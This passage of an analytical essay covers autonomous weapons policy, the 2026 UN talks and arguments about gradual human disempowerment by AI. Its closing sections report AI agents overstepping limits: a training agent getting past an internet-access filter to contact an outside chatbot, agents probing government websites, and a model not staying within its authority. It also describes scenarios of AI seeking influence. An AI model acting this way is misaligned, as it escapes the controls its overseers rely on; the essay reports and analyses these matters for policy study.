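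All these rules bind the Pentagon only if both houses of Congress pass them and the president signs the bill. The committee also proposed a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and Hegseth announced his own plan for one on 30 September. The Autonomous Warfare Command is to combine the forces' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027.

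A new command of this kind needs approval from Congress. According to the planners' memo of 30 November, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. The planners want the command to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy assets that cost more than the weapons used against them. That is a sensible aim for a drone force, and Ukraine's experience supports it. But a commander whom the Pentagon judges by cost and quantity will have an incentive to give each operator more drones to supervise, and the 2023 directive does not require a new review when that happens.

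### Britain, China and Russia

Britain has called for context-appropriate human involvement since 2022. But in 2026 the Financial Times reported that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war, according to a brief mention in 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*. "Choose" could mean anything from recommending a list to attacking without approval, so the report is weak evidence of a change in policy. The campaign group Article 36 complains that Britain has sent diplomats to the UN talks several times a year for more than a decade without supporting a move to negotiations.

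Sources classify China's position differently. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists China among 40 countries that wanted new international law, with the note "on use only". But Amnesty International listed it with the United States, Russia and India as preferring national guidelines or existing law, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. Both descriptions may be fair. A ban on use alone would let a country develop, build and store the weapons, and China's narrow definition from 2018 would exempt any weapon that somebody could stop.

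Russia holds that existing law is enough. Its representative at a UN meeting on military AI was "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

### What the experts' text lost

A UN group of experts spent three years on a text that could become the basis of a treaty. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), its December draft, defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. Under the draft, states would limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They would also review any modification that significantly affected how a weapon chose its targets, which would have helped control gradual upgrades.

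The same draft asked states to ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it could destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", even Israel's Harpy, which can destroy itself, would have complied.

The experts met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September, and American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours of the final day revising the text, according to the Washington Post investigation that IANS summarises. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists most of the cuts:

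| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Law that applies | International law, especially the laws of war | The laws of war only |
| Stages covered | Design, development and use | No reference to design or development |
| How a system must work | Predictably, reliably, and so that people can explain and trace its actions | No such requirement |
| Ethics | States give it due regard | No reference |
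| Human role | Human judgement and control | Kept, as "control and human judgment" |

The predictability requirement was probably the greatest loss. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had pointed out in August that it supported the ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Without the requirement, a state can still promise to anticipate a weapon's effects, but it need not show that the weapon behaves predictably enough for anyone to do so.

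The change in word order matters because "human judgement and control" makes clear that both belong to people, whereas "control and human judgment" could allow software to do the controlling. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the older order but accepted the new one because the rest of the text made clear that people exercise the control.

The Post also reported that diplomats removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. This is harder to confirm, because Human Rights Watch does not list it among the cuts and the December draft had no explicit rule of this kind. The closest clause called for people to assess legal obligations, in particular the effects of a weapon identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Diplomats may have added a stronger rule during 2026, or the Post's sources may have been describing this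 clause.

If the rule did require a person to approve each target, it would have gone much further than the rest of the text. A weapon is autonomous under the group's definition because it attacks without an operator's intervention, so this requirement would have amounted to a ban on autonomous weapons. That would help explain the objections from states that own them. A rule requiring people to check the kinds of target before activating the weapon would have been much easier to accept.

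The text became more precise on one point. The chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, he also explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. As in the American directive, a weapon that people send against such a group might not count as autonomous, so a treaty based on the text would have the same problem when a formation scatters before the drones arrive.

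### The reasons for and against binding rules

States that oppose a treaty argue that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. According to the journalist Olivia Le Poidevin, Russia, India and Türkiye share the American position and want more flexibility than a treaty would allow. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia favour national guidelines, and that the United States sought flexibility even in the non-binding text, especially on human judgement.

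Türkiye explained its reasons in detail on the last day of the experts' meeting. Its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement do not create a new legal standard or require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also wanted to protect legitimate research and industry, and rejected any duty to share source code or training data. Türkiye makes the Kargu-2 attack drone, so it has a commercial interest in these points. But its point about constant control is still reasonable, since even the Red Cross would permit some weapons that act without human approval of each attack.

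Existing law already requires armies to verify their targets, and the UN mission that investigated the school strike in Minab found that the United States had failed in this duty. The weakness of such duties is that they are general, and an army makes the first judgement about which precautions are feasible. Inspectors or journalists could more easily check compliance with a treaty's limits on search times or kinds of target.

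Critics of the opponents also point to a gap in accountability. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will attack, or when. Opponents can answer that the commander is still responsible for using an unpredictable weapon, but that answer would be stronger if they had not removed predictability from the text.

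The UN human rights office fears that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminals will obtain them. A treaty would not bind these groups, but it might reduce the number of such weapons that companies make and sell. To do that, it would have to cover development and production as well as use.

### A two-year mandate

By September, ahead of the decisive meeting in November, 76 states supported negotiating a treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties (55 per cent). In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, according to the Red Cross statement quoted by Anews. About as many voted in 2024 for the weaker step of further consultations.

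However, the convention decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that the review conference in Geneva open negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference agreed on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

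The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November with a mandate for the experts to develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the conference to cancel some of its formal meetings. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

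Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Nakamitsu is right that the mandate asks for an instrument, which goes further than the 2021 conference, which only asked the experts to consider proposals. But the states that objected to "negotiate" can still refuse a binding text in 2028, and the mandate adds no consequences for refusing.

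Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to prepare a separate process outside the convention. Campaigners point to the treaties against anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, which willing states agreed on without the major military powers. In den Bosch warned in March that some countries might break away like this, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

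A separate treaty could have clear limits, since no opponent could veto them, but it would not bind the countries that build most of the weapons. Its members might also leave. Several European states recently left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia, and a country under attack by autonomous drones would have a similar reason to leave a treaty that banned them. A treaty within the convention could bind the major powers, but they will accept it only if it lets them build most of what they want. The experts' new mandate runs until 2028, about a year after the Pentagon expects its Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work.

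## Does the shift continue by itself? Arguments for and against

Most organisations that reduced the human role did not intend to take control away from people. The US Army automated more of Patriot to cope with new missiles, and the software company that doubled its code output never ordered its staff to review less of it. Some researchers think such steps will keep adding up until people can no longer correct the systems that act for them, because any organisation that stops will lose to rivals that continue. Others expect people to resist, or think people can delegate a great deal without losing control.

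### Two early stories

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). He expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can achieve goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell whether it has prevented any, so software designed to lower the count may discourage people from reporting crimes. At first people can fix such failures by choosing better measures, but as the systems grow more complex, people will need software to make the fixes too.

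Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Some states might slow the shift, but he expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. In a worse version of this scenario, some AI systems have learned to seek influence for themselves, and generals who are still formally in command find that their orders have no effect.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, argues in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) that competition drives the shift. He compares competitive pressure to a control loop, like the one in a thermostat. In his account, companies that automate less fall behind, so the economy keeps moving towards faster production whoever takes the next step. Software replaces managers first in one version of his story and engineers first in another, but both versions end with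 automated companies using up resources that people need to survive.

If Critch is right, persuading one company to hold back achieves little. Military AI offers some evidence for this. The Pentagon found other suppliers when Google left Project Maven, and later when Anthropic refused to support fully autonomous weapons. These cases show that a customer can replace a supplier that refuses, but they are not evidence for the catastrophe at the end of Critch's story.

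### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) turned such stories into an explicit argument. They claim that AI could replace people in many small steps until people permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

The argument begins with the idea that AI can substitute for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to harder work. AI may be able to do that harder work too. A company can also copy a program for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training.

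Competition pushes institutions to replace people with AI. Companies that insist on close human oversight become slower and more expensive than their rivals, and states fear falling behind other states. Kulveit and colleagues describe another pressure, which begins even before the AI is good enough to do the work. If people expect a machine to take over a task, they stop learning it and employers stop training them. People then become less able to do the task, which makes the switch to AI more likely.

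The next premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to workers, and most governments depend on taxes from citizens who work. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. Governments also need soldiers, and cannot treat them too badly because soldiers could overthrow the government or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order. Autonomous weapons would weaken both of these restraints on governments.

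Finally, people lose the means to correct the institutions. They may still vote, own shares and sign orders, but with less effect. Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to protect people from another often just moves the problem. If a state taxes AI companies to support citizens who have lost their jobs, the citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes.

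The evidence for these premises is uneven. AI is already a good substitute for people in programming, and competition clearly affects how armies and companies use it. The claim that people would lose the power to correct their institutions is largely a forecast. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70 per cent chance of being true, provided the earlier ones are, should put the chance that all four are true at 24 per cent. On that estimate a permanent loss of control is unlikely, but the risk is still high for such a serious outcome.

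Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, used a simulation to estimate how long the process would take. In the simulation, institutions lost the ability to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about real governments. But it is plausible that the less often people decide, the less able they are to challenge the machine's decisions.

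### The same argument applied to armed forces

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply the theory to weapons. They argue that military leaders will want to replace people with AI systems that are faster and perhaps cheaper, and that refusing may even look irresponsible. Each replacement makes operations harder to follow, so the remaining people supervise them less well.

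One unusual argument is that a country might want its enemies to keep people in control of their weapons. It need not trust the enemy's officers, as long as it thinks they are less dangerous than a machine that pursues a military objective without compassion. Stanislav Petrov, for example, rejected the false missile warning of 1983, and it is an open question whether an automated system would leave room for that kind of disobedience.

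### A race that neither side wants

In a simple model with invented numbers, two countries could both remove people from the loop even though both would prefer to keep them. If only one country removes people, its weapons react faster, so it gains 3 points and its rival loses 3. If both do, neither is faster. But each country that removes people also makes mistaken attacks more likely, and each time both countries lose 2 points from the resulting fighting.

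| | B keeps people in the loop | B removes them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in the loop** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: +1 |
| **A removes them** | A: +1, B: −5 | A: −4, B: −4 |

Suppose B keeps people in the loop. A gets 0 if it does the same and 1 if it removes them. If B removes its people, A gets −5 by keeping its own and −4 by removing them. Removing people is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both end up at −4 when they could have had 0.

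The table also shows why Fujimoto and Benz want rivals to care about each other's supervision. When A removes people, it gains 1 point and B loses 5.

The trap exists only if speed is worth more to a country than its own losses from the extra errors. If being faster were worth 1 point, a country that removed people would lose 1 point overall, and both countries would keep them without any agreement. Speed is probably worth too little to create the trap in many planned attacks, such as the Ukrainian strike on the warehouse in Borysivka. The model fits missile defence much better. But leaders act on what they believe speed is worth, and a supplier of fast weapons has a reason to exaggerate its value.

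### What would change the result

**Liability for errors could remove the incentive to automate.** In the table, a country that removes people suffers only half the damage from its mistakes. If it had to compensate its rival for the other half, it would gain 3 points from speed but lose 4 to errors, so it would keep its people. Courts can impose such liability on companies, but rarely on countries at war. Some errors, however, also hurt the side that makes them. Patriot missiles killed allied airmen in 2003, and American commanders restricted the system within weeks.

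**Verification.** Suppose both countries promise to keep people in the loop, and A secretly removes its own. If B finds out at once, it removes its people too, and A gets −4 instead of +1. If the probability of being caught is p, A's expected result is 1 − 5p, so A should expect to lose by cheating once p exceeds 20 per cent.

Software is hard to inspect, and no instrument can show from outside whether a drone needs a person's approval. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. The treaty against biological weapons has never had a formal verification system, partly because the same research serves medicine and weapons, and Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder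 to verify.

One proposal is to study whether limits on computing power could help, since inspectors can measure computing power. Such limits might restrain the training of large models, but they might not cover a drone's target lock, which runs on a small onboard computer.

Gradual change makes verification harder. An inspector might notice that an army had abolished its control room, but not that each supervisor now watched four drones instead of two. If the gain and the harm from a step are both a tenth as large, the 20 per cent threshold stays the same, but the chance of detecting the step is probably much lower.

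Rivals who expect to face each other for years have more to lose by cheating. Suppose the two countries play the game repeatedly, and B removes its people for good once it discovers that A has cheated. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, A gains only if it can hide the cheating for at least 16 rounds. If that chance falls to 50 per cent, three rounds are enough. Cooperation is therefore harder to maintain when a government thinks the next battle may be the last.

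### Will people resist?

The sociological objection is that people will resist the shift. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes the problem worse. They leave out protest, organised resistance and open conflict, which have often changed the course of a technology. He cites the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the recent campaign by American screenwriters for rules on AI. He also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform across the world, because Europe, China and the United States have different institutions.

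Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this critique. They ask why people would not notice the problem and coordinate to stop it, and answer that companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence politics and public opinion. They also think a government with automated surveillance and security forces could put down a revolt that earlier governments would have had to take seriously.

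Jedlička is right that the gradual account treats resistance too briefly. People have already pushed back several times, from Google's employees to the states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons. But his examples give his argument limited support, because he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest interrupted them, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. His critique gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but it does not show that resistance would succeed.

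Resistance is also likely to be weaker in armed forces than in companies. Soldiers, unlike screenwriters, generally cannot strike, and during a war the public may see a demand for slower weapons as help for the enemy.

### Delegating without losing control

People often hand over decisions without becoming powerless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point by defining permanent disempowerment as people losing both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Depending on a system or temporarily losing control of it is not enough. By this standard, a company whose software pays all its invoices is still in control if it can change the payment rules or switch the software off.

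Management theory describes how a person in charge can keep control of delegated work. The usual tools, according to economists, are a clear statement of what the subordinate may do, regular reports, and limits that make deviations easy to detect and correct. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that these tools can work for AI agents but considers them incomplete, because an agent needs its employer's expectations made explicit before it starts, while human subordinates learn many of them through training and conversation.

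People can also keep the power to change the rules on paper but lose it in practice. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI advice, where a system that proposes the options can gain real authority even though a manager still signs off on the decision. Outside suppliers can weaken control too. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) notes that public bodies often have to accept a vendor's standard tools, so they cannot fully set the terms on which they delegate.

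A practical test is how hard it would be for people to take the authority back. At the company that doubled its code, people were reviewing about 211 of every 310 changes. To return to the old rate of 89 per cent, they would have to review 276, which is 31 per cent more, or the company would have to make about a quarter fewer changes. The company could manage either, so it could still reverse course, though this would be harder after ten years without training new reviewers.

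### Is a weak human check worth keeping?

Keeping people in a task they do badly may protect nobody. Critch describes two versions of a "flash war". In one, a country's warning system retaliates automatically. In the other, officers receive the warning and have orders to retaliate. When the system malfunctions, both versions end in the same war, because the officers have no other source of information.

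*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that organisations may put people into a chain of decisions merely to absorb the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the rest. Such a role can be worse than none, because if a company can blame the clerk who clicked "approve", liability no longer gives it a reason to fix the software.

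This is a strong objection to token approvals. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands supports it, because human approval would have added very little to the automatic check. But it does not refute Kulveit and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with the power people have because an institution needs them. A soldier who cannot spot an error in a target list can still refuse to shoot at protesters. A reviewer who signs whatever appears on the screen neither catches errors nor refuses orders. An organisation could therefore hand the checking to software and still need people's consent for the few decisions where a refusal would matter.

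### The pauses of August and September 2026

Two leading AI companies paused some of their work within weeks of each other, although Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make pulling back difficult. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused riskier training exercises for several weeks.

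On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

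Several things made these pauses possible. Each company could stop its own systems without anyone's permission. The August pauses affected training and testing, so customers could keep using the models already on sale. The incidents were public and embarrassing, and more of them would have damaged the companies themselves. In the model, such damage makes automation less attractive. Both companies also had problems at about the same time, so neither had to let a rival without problems pull ahead. Christiano had expected a serious response only after a clear warning, and the attack on Hugging Face was such a warning.

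The companies did not publish what the pauses cost. The August pauses can't have been ruinous, because OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. That later decision probably cost more than the pauses. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority.

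The pauses are good evidence that stopping is possible despite competition, but weak evidence of a lasting reversal. They delayed some systems but did not put people back in the loop for systems already in use. Anthropic made automatic approval the default for many Claude Code users in August, the same month it reported its own pauses. In February it had weakened an earlier promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is the reasoning the table predicts.

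### Could an army at war do the same?

An army that switches off a weapon can lose people the same night. OpenAI's rivals could at most gain customers while it paused, but Russia would keep sending drones if Ukraine grounded its interceptors. No authority can halt both sides of a war at once the way an exchange can halt all its traders. The closest military parallel to such a pause is the set of restrictions placed on Patriot in 2003, which did little harm only because Iraq had stopped firing ballistic missiles.

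A lack of trained staff is another obstacle to returning to manual control. Flying interceptors by hand would take many more operators than selecting targets for them, and an army cannot train those operators during a raid. It would have to keep enough people in practice beforehand, an expense that looks wasteful as long as the automatic system works.

A partial withdrawal is much more realistic. An army could leave its missile defences on automatic and still suspend its use of software-generated target lists after a strike on a school, because it usually chooses when to carry out planned attacks. Commanders would find this easier if they had agreed before the war which incidents would trigger a suspension and who could lift it. Otherwise, the officers deciding whether to pause will be the ones who need the next day's targets.
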